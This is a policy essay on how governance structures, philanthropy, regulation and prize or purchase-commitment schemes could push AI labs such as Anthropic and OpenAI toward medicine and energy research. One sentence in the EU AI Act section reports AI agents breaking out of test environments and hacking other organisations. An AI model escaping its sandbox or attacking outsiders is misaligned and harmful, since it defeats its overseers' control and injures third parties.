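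Anthropic replies that the trustees are independent enough to judge the balance because they gain nothing from a higher share price. Dario Amodei added on the day of the listing that the new money put the company in a stronger position and so strengthened its resolve "to do the right thing". There is some evidence for this in the founders' letter, which says that Anthropic gave up substantial revenue by holding back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards. But both the promise and the example concern safety, and a founder could be very strict about dangerous models and still think that selling coding tools is the best use of nearly every chip.

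### The foundation above OpenAI

Under the capped-profit structure OpenAI adopted in 2019, early investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and any returns above that would go to its nonprofit parent. The nonprofit would have received a huge sum under this rule if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history, but nothing if OpenAI grew only 50-fold.

In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares and made the business a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26 per cent stake, according to Stokel-Walker. The foundation now gains as soon as the shares rise, but it has lost its claim on all returns above the cap.

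Events at OpenAI had already shown that the nonprofit's legal control may not be enough. In November 2023 its board fired Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Some reports attributed the firing partly to safety concerns, while an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust. In either case, the directors had the legal authority to dismiss him, but the company would have lost nearly all its staff if employees had carried out their threat.

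Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in a paper that Gioino (2026) summarises in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop the company's Israeli licensee from selling the ice cream. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell it, the reverse of what the directors wanted. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians with no stake in the business can hurt both investors and the cause they are meant to protect.

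Fried preferred Anthropic's trust because investors could end it, which he thought would make the trustees careful. He said this in June, and investors now also need the founders' agreement to end the trust. If he is right about why the old arrangement was workable, the trustees now have more reason to worry about the founders than about investors.

Gioino counts only three companies with guardians who can override investors, which is very little evidence. Denmark has a similar arrangement that is older and has been more successful. The charitable Novo Nordisk Foundation has controlled the drug company Novo Nordisk for decades through shares with extra votes, while other investors own most of the company's capital. The foundation gives away more than $1 billion a year. It also owns a large part of the company, so it loses money if it damages the business. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar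 financial stake in its company, but Anthropic's trustees do not.

The OpenAI Foundation also has more formal power than Anthropic's trust. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, it can appoint and remove every director of the company. Its Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own standards.

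Most of the people who would use these powers sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement is better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she thinks that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Fried argues that Altman picked the current board and that its members are no more constrained than their predecessors in 2023. OpenAI has made two partial exceptions to the overlap between the boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined it in September, attends the company's board without a vote.

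### A tenth of the chips

Suppose Anthropic's board considers giving a tenth of the company's computing power to work on a disease whose patients can't pay. At the third quarter's rate of spending, the project would use about $1 billion of computing and infrastructure each quarter. The company took in about $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, so the same chips might otherwise have supported about $1.7 billion in quarterly sales.

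The managers would probably propose the project, and they might not have to ask the board. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring managers to take even the release of a dangerous model to the board. The trustees could advise but couldn't order the work. Anthropic's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

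Some of the people involved might well be sympathetic. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works on health care in poorer countries. In April the trust put Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis on Anthropic's board.

The project goes ahead if four of the seven directors vote for it. Public shareholders can't vote the board out, because the founders and the trust together choose every director. The founders could replace their three directors or try to dissolve the trust. A shareholder with $2 million of stock could sue, but would have to show that the directors were ill-informed, had a conflict of interest or had done something no sensible person would approve. The board would almost certainly win if it had read a serious plan and could afford the cost.

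If four directors vote against the project, patients can't sue. A shareholder who wanted it could sue but would face the same test, and the board could answer that the company needs the chips to keep up with OpenAI and pay its suppliers. The trustees could replace some directors at the next opportunity, though replacing a majority might require the founders' consent.

At OpenAI, the foundation could replace a board that refused. Otherwise the outcome is much the same.

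| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can approve the project? | A majority of directors, or managers if the board leaves it to them | The same |
| Who can replace directors who refuse? | The trust for three or four seats, the founders for three | The foundation for every seat |
| Who can sue over the balance? | Shareholders with $2 million of stock | Shareholders with 2%, worth about $17 billion in March |
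| Who speaks for the public? | The trust | The foundation, with state attorneys general supervising it as a charity |
| Does the stated purpose require the project? | No | No |

OpenAI's threshold for lawsuits is higher because the company has stayed private. Its safety committee could not order the disease project either, because the committee's special power is to stop or change things that look unsafe. An attorney general might act if the foundation abandoned its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". That mission is broad enough to cover both a disease project and a free chatbot, and Anthropic's purpose is just as broad.

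The structure does give directors some freedom. If they want to spend $4 billion a year on disease, they can say openly that they are doing it for patients, and outside shareholders can do little about it. Anthropic has used some of this freedom on its small drug-discovery programme for neglected diseases, although the programme may also help it win customers. A critic who thinks the laboratories choose the wrong work would have to persuade a dozen or so people, which may be easier than changing a market. However, those people also signed the computing contracts that the company now has to pay for.

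### From shares to grants

A second approach is for the company to operate for profit while part of its value is given away through a fund that holds its shares. Sales raise the company's expected profits and therefore its share price, and the fund sells shares to pay scientists. Because the fund doesn't need to earn a return on the research, it can support work on antibiotics or prevention, where low returns deter companies. The cash can also pay for clinics, animals and nurses, which donated computing time can't.

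The OpenAI Foundation could do this on a very large scale. Its 26 per cent stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion at the $852 billion valuation investors put on the company in March. When OpenAI restructured, it announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion, about 11 per cent of the stake's March value, to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but set no deadline. At the earlier illustrative cost of $1.2 billion per approved drug, the full $25 billion would pay for about 20 drugs, or about ten if half the money went to resilience.

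Its first health programme, AI for Alzheimer's, began in April 2026 and supports scientists looking for better treatments. Alzheimer's is a slightly odd choice for a funder meant to support work that markets neglect, because the disease has millions of patients in rich countries and drug companies have spent heavily on it. The case for donor funding is stronger at the early stages, because prevention trials can use up much of a patent's term.

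Public Data for Health, which followed in September, addresses the gap in the market better, because companies rarely pay for data that also help their rivals. Mahajan and Trefethen describe one grant to the University of North Carolina, for work on personalised cancer vaccines. Scientists now predict from a tumour's genes which targets appear on the surface of its cells. The university will measure those targets directly in hundreds of tumours, along with the immune system's response, and publish the results for anyone to use in training models. Another grantee, OpenADMET, will run blind competitions to predict how drugs move through the body, similar to the one AlphaFold 2 won.

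The first grants in this programme come to about half a per cent of the $25 billion. On its home page, the OpenAI Foundation lists two other programmes, one on resilience and one on helping charities use AI, and it recently announced work on forecasts for smallholder farmers. It gives no yearly total for its grants, so it is hard to judge how fast it is turning the pledge into research. For comparison, American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets each year, which would be $11 billion on a stake of this size. The rule doesn't cover public charities, the category under which OpenAI's nonprofit has traditionally filed its taxes.

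The foundation also can't easily sell its OpenAI shares to fund grants, because the company hasn't listed them. The foundation has to find private buyers or wait, so the delay in OpenAI's listing may delay some of the giving.

One of the two main sources of Anthropic's giving is its Public Benefit Fund, into which the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of its stock. At the $83 offer price, which Anthropic confirmed when the sale closed, they were worth about $70 billion. They are non-voting N shares, which become ordinary A shares when an unrelated buyer acquires them. Anthropic doesn't plan to pay dividends, so the fund would normally have to sell shares to raise cash. It would have to sell them slowly, because its stake is worth three-quarters as much as the record-breaking public offering.

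The founders have promised even more. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic stock, according to Lichtenberg, though Ortutay describes it as 80 per cent of their wealth. Each owns about 240 million shares, so at the offer price the seven pledges total about $112 billion. The F share allows the founders to honour these pledges without losing control.

That is more than four times OpenAI's pledge and roughly 12 times the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation. But it depends on seven people keeping a promise about their own property, and such pledges are usually moral commitments rather than enforceable contracts. The founders can also choose what to support. If most of the money went to preventing AI catastrophes, it might be very well spent but do little for medicine or energy.

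### Laboratories without shareholders

A nonprofit laboratory has no investors whose interests it must balance. The Arc Institute in California, whose scientists study complex diseases, began in 2021 with $650 million from donors, including Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe. In 2025, working with Nvidia, its scientists released Evo 2 without having to show who would buy it. The model was trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species and other sources, and anyone can download it.

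These sums are small by frontier standards. Arc's $650 million would cover Anthropic's computing and infrastructure for about six days. Small budgets matter less for specialised models, which can be as cheap to train as AlphaFold 2 was, but they rule out building a general-purpose frontier model. A nonprofit that needs one has to rent it from a company, and so still depends on commercial investment.

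Success can also lead a nonprofit to start a business. FutureHouse, a San Francisco nonprofit, built AI agents that search papers and analyse biological data. In late 2025 it set up a company, Edison Scientific, to sell such tools and raise money from investors. OpenAI, also founded as a nonprofit, had set up its own for-profit company six years earlier.

A nonprofit laboratory without paying customers can spend years on something few scientists want before its donors notice. Companies mostly avoid this problem because their customers can leave. Blind tests such as the one for predicting protein structures help, but only some fields have them.

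### Giving that depends on the share price

Charity funded by AI shares depends, awkwardly, on the high valuations that critics blame for the problem. On 4 December, when Anthropic's shares rose 11 per cent, the Public Benefit Fund gained about $7.7 billion, about 60 times the value of the OpenAI Foundation's first data grants. The fund would lose a similar amount if the shares fell as sharply.

If customers stopped buying AI, the laboratories would cut science projects that earn nothing, and the foundation money that might have supported those projects instead would shrink at the same time. Older foundations face this problem too. Novo Nordisk's shares lost more than half their value in the year to mid-2025, and its foundation lost much of its wealth as a result. Ordinary research donors can also be exposed. The Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a large nonprofit that builds AI models of cells, depends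 on a fortune made from Meta's shares.

A fund can protect itself by selling early and buying safer assets, but it then misses any later growth in the shares it sold. The OpenAI Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion when the foundation received it. If it could have sold everything then, it would have missed about $90 billion of growth by March, several times its whole pledge. Trustees who expect AI companies to keep growing will want to keep their shares, which delays the research that selling them would fund.

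The subtler effect is on the people who run the companies. A founder who means to give away 80 per cent of a $20 billion stake has a charitable reason to want the price higher. If the disease project in the earlier case cut Anthropic's value by 2 per cent, or $30 billion, the founders' pledges would fall by about $2.2 billion and the Public Benefit Fund by $1.4 billion. A generous founder might conclude that patients would do better if the company sold more software and donated the proceeds. That could be correct for a disease that needs trials and clinics more than computing power. But a company that followed this reasoning would choose its projects exactly as a profit-seeking one would.

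## Regulation that changes what is profitable to build

A company with a public purpose may still choose its projects by how much they earn, which a government can change. Most AI regulation is designed to limit the harm companies cause rather than to change what their projects earn, and a company can avoid causing harm without working on problems such as malaria.

### What the EU AI Act asks of laboratories

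The European Union's AI Act requires every developer of general-purpose models to keep technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

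The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and order corrections. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

The first formal investigations will probably concern AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. Either way, the Commission will not consider whether the companies should have used their chips for medicine instead.

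The EU AI Act addresses the direction of research only in Recital 142, which encourages member states to fund AI that helps disabled people, reduces inequality or meets environmental targets. The recital is explanatory and creates no duties.

Some of the Act's other rules may push companies slightly away from what society needs. As adopted in 2024, the Act classed AI as high-risk if it needs outside approval as a medical device or helps keep an electricity supply safe. Coding assistants usually aren't classed as high-risk. The extra checks may well be worth their cost, since a wrong diagnosis can kill someone, but they make medical and energy products more expensive to develop than office software. According to the European Commission, the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

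### Changing the firm's sums

A rule changes the direction of research if it affects the share of value a firm captures, the delay or the cost more for some projects than for others. In the earlier hypothetical example, the firm would lose $0.75 billion on an antibiotic project and make $1.6 billion on a coding tool. These figures give a sense of how much different rules might change the firm's incentives.

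| Change to the antibiotic project | Net value to the firm |
| --- | --- |
| None | −$0.75 billion |
| Sales begin after 5 years, not 10 | −$0.50 billion |
| A tax credit repays half the cost | −$0.25 billion |
| Higher reimbursement raises the captured share from 2% to 10% | +$0.24 billion |
| All three | +$2.0 billion |

A laboratory with enough chips and staff for both projects would need only the higher reimbursement to build both. If it could build only one, it would still choose the coding tool unless it got all three.

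Carbon prices raise the share of a clean technology's benefits that its developer can capture. With a carbon price of $80 a tonne, the power company in the earlier battery example would pay up to $180 million a year for the battery, instead of $100 million. The EU has run a market in emission permits since 2005, while the United States has no national carbon price. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016) that carmakers facing higher tax-inclusive fuel prices patented more clean technology and less dirty technology. They also found that companies tend to continue the kind of research they have done before, which is a reason to act early.

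**Liability** makes a developer pay for harm to outsiders. If hidden errors in the coding tool cost other people $1 billion and courts made the developer pay, its profit would fall from $1.6 billion to about $0.7 billion. New EU rules due to apply from 9 December 2026 treat software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under federal product-liability rules.

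Under liability law, a company has to pay the people it injures, but nobody pays it for the infections it prevents. Stricter liability could therefore discourage medical work, which carries an obvious risk of injury.

Medical approval and reimbursement affect how soon a product can be sold and how much it earns. Regulators can shorten trials by accepting early measurements instead of waiting for survival data, as they often do for blood cancers. Insurers and governments decide whether a hospital gets paid for using a tool. In 2020, for example, Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke.

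Vaccines provide good evidence that policies affecting profits influence research. Between 1986 and 1993, US officials shielded makers of certain childhood vaccines from most lawsuits, recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants and extended Medicare coverage to flu vaccines. Amy Finkelstein found in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004) that these changes were associated with 2.5 times as many trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases.

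Energy regulators have a similar power over utilities. The utility in the earlier example earned a return only on a new line. If the regulator let the utility keep a tenth of the $480 million that software would save its customers, the utility would gain $48 million without financing the line. Britain's regulator has applied a version of this idea since 2013 by treating much of companies' running costs and investment alike.

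**Taxes and credits** change the relative return on different kinds of work. Since 1983, the United States has given companies tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales for drugs that treat rare diseases. Nothing comparable exists for AI that works on neglected needs, and most economists who propose AI taxes have other aims. For example, *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) calculates that a government should start taxing AI when office workers begin to consider moving to manual jobs.

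A tax on every token, the small unit of text in which developers measure AI use, would charge a biologist and an advertising agency alike, so it would shrink all projects that depend on AI without favouring the most useful ones. How the revenue is spent may matter more. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a token tax reduces inequality if it pays for a universal basic income, reduces it less if it subsidises labour, and increases inequality if it subsidises AI.

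**Duties to share** give others access to what a laboratory has. An EU law adopted in 2025 will require many holders of health data to make that data available for approved research, mostly from 2029. This should lower the cost of research for everyone else, though a company that expects to have to share its next dataset may not collect it.

A government could apply the same idea to computing power by requiring a laboratory to set aside a share for researchers. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, 3 per cent of its computing and infrastructure would be worth about $1.2 billion a year. Researchers could use those chips for work with no customers, whatever Anthropic thought of the project. A levy of 1 per cent on revenue would raise about $680 million a year, which could also pay for trials. Neither requirement would much change how the laboratory ranks its own projects.

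### Korinek and Stiglitz on steering AI

*Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) presents the most complete theory of how a government might redirect AI. Korinek and Stiglitz focus on workers' incomes and ask whether a government should favour technologies that raise wages, even if that somewhat reduces total output.

A 2021 version of *Steering Technological Progress* sets out the basic model in full. In this model, people differ in how much labour and capital they own, and competitive firms choose whichever technology produces the most. An imaginary planner assigns a weight to each person's welfare and knows how every technology would affect every wage.

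If the planner can move money between people at no cost, she lets firms maximise output and then shares it out. If she can't move money at all, technology is her only way to help the poor. She then sets this tax on each technology:

tax = −(effect of the technology on earnings) × (covariance of ownership and need)

The first bracket measures how the technology changes the pay of a given kind of labour or the return on capital. The second is positive if people who have more of that labour or capital also benefit more from an extra dollar than others do. A technology that cuts poor workers' pay is therefore taxed, and one that raises it is subsidised.

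Suppose that in their automation example output is highest when machines do 40 per cent of tasks, and call that output 100. In this model, the owners of the machines then receive 40 and workers receive 60. If the planner limits automation to 30 per cent of tasks, output falls by about 2 per cent to 97.9, but workers receive 70 per cent of it, or 68.5, a gain of 14 per cent. A costless transfer would be better still, because it could give workers the same 68.5 and leave the owners with 31.5 rather than 29.4.

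Real governments can redistribute, but taxes and benefits have costs. In Korinek and Stiglitz's 2025 version, which includes those costs, steering becomes more useful as they rise.

The case for steering also depends on how much labour is worth. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and better-directed technology would add 10 per cent, or $5,000. If AI halves the wage, the same steering adds $2,500, but the worker may need that more than the original $5,000. If the wage falls to $1,000, steering adds $100, which helps very little however poor the worker is. Meanwhile, machines are producing plenty that a government could tax, so once wages fall below some threshold, it should rely more on redistribution. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches the compatible result that AI that raises total output can leave every group of workers better off if those who gain compensate those who lose.

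Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that their approach would be hard to follow in practice and offer it as a guide. In *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Korinek suggests milder measures, including lower taxes on labour and a review of publicly funded AI research for its effect on jobs.

### What carries over to medicine and energy

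A planner who cared only about wages could make poor choices in medicine. Korinek favours diagnostic AI that advises doctors over AI that replaces them. That seems sensible where there are plenty of doctors, but a village with no doctor might benefit far more from a system that works without one.

Other parts of the theory fit medicine and energy much better. In the 2021 version, a planner can help poorer people by directing progress towards the goods they disproportionately buy, such as a cheap malaria drug. The 2025 version also covers technologies that improve people's lives directly, for example by providing cleaner air or protection from infection. Under its equations, such technologies should be subsidised according to what everyone affected would pay for the improvement.

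This subsidy is justified even if redistribution costs nothing. Money can replace a lost wage, but it can't buy a patient a cure that nobody has developed, so the argument for moving from steering to redistribution doesn't apply to medical research or clean energy. Korinek and Stiglitz themselves conclude that as labour loses value, steering should focus more on human well-being.

### Proposals to make companies bear the cost of risk

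Current American proposals are mostly about safety. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a plan to align AI companies' commercial incentives with national security. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) argues that rigid rules would struggle to keep up with AI, and recommends four ways to make safety pay:

- Companies would disclose more, so that customers and investors could favour the safer ones.
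- Congress would settle in advance who is liable when people misuse AI or it goes out of control.
- Government would support a market in AI insurance.
- Public agencies would use their own purchases to reward safe products.

Insurance could be quite effective, because insurers that expect to pay for accidents have reason to charge careless laboratories more. None of this would make neglected research profitable, but some of the same tools could be used to do so. Public agencies could order software for the grid as well as safer chatbots. CNAS also wants approvals for AI infrastructure to include basic safety conditions, and a government could use the same approvals to require that a share of computing time be set aside for research.

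Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also focuses on harm. It calls for stronger powers, including legal authority to block models that pose catastrophic risks, and for penalties tied to global revenue that rise with each violation.

Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a "Public Risk Statement" alongside its share prospectus. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks, including a fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people in the Netherlands and the trauma of Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content. The statement would cover, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. He points out that the prospectus never mentions deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely too much on AI.

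Investors might use such a statement, since harm to outsiders can lead to lawsuits. But it would list what a company has done, which leaves out the undone work that critics complain about. It would be much more relevant if it also included the share of computing power that goes to science and the research requests that managers refused.

| Measure | What it changes for the firm | Status in December 2026 |
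| --- | --- | --- |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Cost of unsafe or undocumented models | In force |
| Carbon price | Revenue from clean technology | In force in the EU, not across the United States |
| Liability for defective AI | Cost of harming others | EU rules apply from 9 December; US bill introduced in 2025 |
| Medical approval and reimbursement | Delay and revenue | In force |
| Tax credit for rare-disease drugs | Cost of research | In force in the United States |
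| Sharing of health data | Cost of other people's research | EU law adopted, mostly applies from 2029 |
| Taxes by type of AI | Relative return | Idea |
| Sharing of computing power or revenue | Resources available to outsiders | Idea |
| CNAS's insurance and procurement plans | Return on safety | Idea |
| Public Risk Statement | Reputation and access to capital | Idea |

### Where such rules could go wrong

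Regulators may not know which work is valuable. Even the effect of a finished product can be hard to predict. Ride-hailing apps made drivers more productive by finding them passengers faster, but Korinek and Stiglitz think this probably lowered drivers' pay, because demand for rides didn't grow enough to absorb the extra supply. Subsidising every tool that makes workers more productive could therefore hurt some of them.

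A carbon price largely avoids this problem because it rewards every measured cut in emissions, including cuts from inventions officials have never heard of. Medicine has no equally simple measure, but an insurer can wait for trial results before deciding what to pay. Research credits are riskier because a government grants them before anyone knows whether the work will succeed.

Companies may also relabel existing work to claim a subsidy, which would be especially easy with general-purpose models. The hypothetical laboratory spends $10 billion on training a model and $100 million on purely scientific projects. A 20 per cent credit for scientific AI would cost the government $20 million if only the projects counted, and about $2 billion if the laboratory could also claim the training. China has had this problem with tax cuts for companies that spend enough on research. Zhao Chen and colleagues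 estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021) that 24 per cent of the research spending companies reported was really something else. Relabelling is harder when payment depends on a result, such as an approved drug or a measured cut in emissions.

Lobbying is a harder problem to solve. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose AI rules it considers too strict. Companies that can spend that much on elections could also lobby over which kinds of AI qualify for a credit. Simple rules give them fewer definitions to dispute, though even the EU's carbon market gave many factories free permits for years.

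Finally, companies may move the work elsewhere. Daniel Wilson found in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) that nearly all the extra research that American states gained from tax credits was drawn away from other states. Rules based on the customer's location are harder to avoid. The EU AI Act covers foreign companies that sell models in Europe, and Medicare can pay for stroke software wherever its developer is based. Carbon prices are easier to avoid. A company can serve users in Paris from a data centre in Texas without paying the EU's carbon price, because the EU's carbon charge on imports covers goods such as cement and steel but not AI services.

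These rules work best where buyers already exist. A regulator can make an insurer pay more for a cancer test, but most people with sleeping sickness have no insurer. To give developers revenue for treating them, a government or charity has to supply it, for instance by promising in advance to buy a drug that works.

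## Prizes and purchase commitments that pay for results

Pull funding can create a market for treatments that patients can't pay for. A funder defines a result, such as a drug that cures sleeping sickness, commits money that it can't take back, and pays whoever delivers the result. Push funding, such as a grant, pays for the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

The commitment has to be binding because a developer has little bargaining power once it has spent its own money. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a vaccine that costs $2 a dose to make. A government buying for poor patients can then offer $2.10, and the company will probably accept, because the $1 billion is already spent and 10 cents a dose is better than nothing. A company that expects this won't develop the vaccine. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and *Designing Advance Market Commitments for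 New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) models how a promise made before the company invests can solve it.

Such promises take several forms. A prize is a single payment for reaching a goal, even if the winner has nothing to sell. Milestone payments come in stages, for example when a drug enters human trials and again when regulators approve it. In an advance market commitment, the funder adds to the price of each unit that buyers order. The seller agrees to keep its own price low and earns nothing if nobody orders the product. A subscription is a fixed yearly fee for access to a product, however much of it the buyer uses. Subscriptions suit new antibiotics because they give the seller no reason to encourage doctors to prescribe more.

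### What a promise costs

In the hypothetical antibiotic project, the laboratory would lose $0.75 billion, so a grant of that size today would let it break even. A payment in year ten would have to be about $3.0 billion to do the same, because a firm that discounts at 15 per cent a year treats $4.05 in ten years as worth $1 now. If computing power is too scarce for both projects, the antibiotic would also have to earn more than the $1.6 billion profit from the coding tool.

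A government that discounts at 3 per cent could cover the $3.0 billion by setting aside $2.3 billion today and letting it grow.

| Aim | Grant today | Payment in year ten | Cost of that payment in today's money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break even on the antibiotic | $0.75 billion | $3.0 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Beat the coding tool | $2.4 billion | $9.6 billion | $7.1 billion |

The promise costs the government three times as much as the grant, entirely because the laboratory discounts future payments at a higher rate than the government does. If the laboratory discounted at 10 per cent, the promise would still cost about twice as much as the grant.

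Prizes spare the funder from paying for failures, as their supporters often point out, but a developer that knows it may fail will want a larger prize to make up for that risk. If the antibiotic search has a one-in-ten chance of success, the laboratory would need a prize of about $30 billion, because it expects to collect only one time in ten. A government that gave grants to ten such searches would spend $7.5 billion. If it offered prizes instead, it would expect to pay one winner $30 billion in year ten, or about $23 billion in today's money, which is still three times the cost of the grants.

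Pull funding is therefore worth its extra cost only if it leads to better projects or more effort. Suppose five laboratories apply for money and only one has a workable approach. Each laboratory knows whether its own approach works, but the government doesn't. If the government gives all five a grant, it spends $3.8 billion, and the other four lose nothing by applying as long as they spend only the grant. If it promises to pay for the result instead, those four don't apply, and the promise costs $2.3 billion. With three applicants, the two methods would cost about the same.

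This advantage disappears if the researchers are as uncertain as the officials, which is common in early research. The argument about effort applies more widely. A laboratory with a grant can move its best chemists to a commercial product and keep the money, but a laboratory that has to deliver an antibiotic to be paid would risk its payment by doing the same.

Milestone payments reduce the cost of waiting. If the government paid the laboratory in year three, for a molecule that had passed early safety tests, $1.1 billion would be enough, at a cost to the government of about $1.0 billion in present value. But the government would be buying a promising molecule instead of a cure, and the laboratory, already paid in full, would have little reason to finish the trials.

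### The pneumococcal vaccine

The best-documented purchase commitment in medicine was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. The World Health Organization estimated in 2007 that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to the scheme, which opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries.

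According to Gavi, manufacturers had to commit to supplying part of a target of 200 million doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. A company's share of the fund matched its share of the target. In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target, so each was entitled to $225 million. The fund paid this as an extra $3.50 on roughly the first fifth of the doses, so each company received $7 for those and $3.50 or less for the rest.

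The link to capacity was important because, if the fund had paid a bonus on each dose instead, a single manufacturer could have built a small factory and still eventually collected all the money.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) reports that the scheme had reached more than 150 million children and that the vaccine had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. By then the price had fallen to $2.90 a dose, and the Serum Institute of India was reportedly planning to charge $2 for a new version. Lower-income countries in the Americas were paying $12 or more, and the US government was paying $137.

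The pneumococcal vaccine clearly did a lot of good, but nobody knows how much of it would have happened without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues compared it with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. They calculate that 67 million fewer infants would have received it if coverage had grown as slowly as for rotavirus. A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence, and the three economists had helped to design the scheme. Gavi's final evaluation compared the vaccine with three others and also concluded that the commitment had probably raised coverage, though demand might have been high anyway.

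The evidence that the commitment led to new research is much weaker. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000 but was too expensive for poor countries. Versions for the strains common in those countries were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge. Gavi's evaluation found no evidence that the scheme had sped up the development of new vaccines, although it did encourage companies to put several doses in one vial, which made supply cheaper. The scheme is therefore fairly good evidence that a promise can get factories built, but the antibiotic project depends on discovering a new drug.

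MSF also thinks donors paid too much. Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82 per cent of the fund, while the Serum Institute was awarded $75 million in 2020. Even so, supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the important figure is the lowest price a company will accept, which may be well above its manufacturing cost. They argue that offering too much wastes some of the donors' money, but offering too little may leave children without the vaccine. On their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse. This reasoning is sensible, but a company that knows donors follow it can ask for more. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that at least one manufacturer would probably have joined for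 less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

### Britain's antibiotic subscription

Britain has tried to fix the weak market for new antibiotics by paying for access to them. NHS England says the annual fee is fixed and based mainly on a drug's value to the health service. In July 2022 it signed pilot contracts for Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime with avibactam. Each was worth £10 million a year, according to National Health Executive's *NHS set to expand pioneering pharma agreement*.

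The pilot used detailed economic models to value the drugs, but the results were very uncertain. The expanded scheme uses a simpler points system, with fees of up to £20 million a year. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that activity against the bacteria that most concern the World Health Organization counts for 12.2 per cent of the score and stability in storage for 2.7 per cent.

The expansion has been slow. NHS England invited bids in August 2024 for contracts that were due to start in April 2026. *Antimicrobials* (Hodgson, 2026), a health minister's written answer to Parliament in June 2026, said a panel was still assessing the products. The contracts will now start in 2027, according to *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (Marshall, 2026). The Public Accounts Committee, Parliament's spending watchdog, praised the model as "world-leading" in *Antimicrobial resistance*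 (2025), but the delay may matter more to a company deciding whether to begin a ten-year search.

Both pilot drugs were already on the market, so the pilot could show that a health service can pay for antibiotics this way, but not that doing so will lead to new ones. Some respondents to NHS England's consultation doubted that the fees were large enough to encourage more research. The invented project supports their doubts. At $1.30 to the pound, the maximum fee is $26 million a year. If a laboratory received that for ten years from the launch of its antibiotic, the fees would be worth about $150 million at launch. About 20 health systems would each have to pay that much for the laboratory to break even.

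Britain is too small a part of the world drug market to be reasonably expected to pay for a new antibiotic alone. The European Union adopted a reform of its medicines law on 25 November 2026 that includes a voluntary subscription model, according to the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026). The model's effect will depend on how many governments join and what they pay.

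### Prizes for science done with AI

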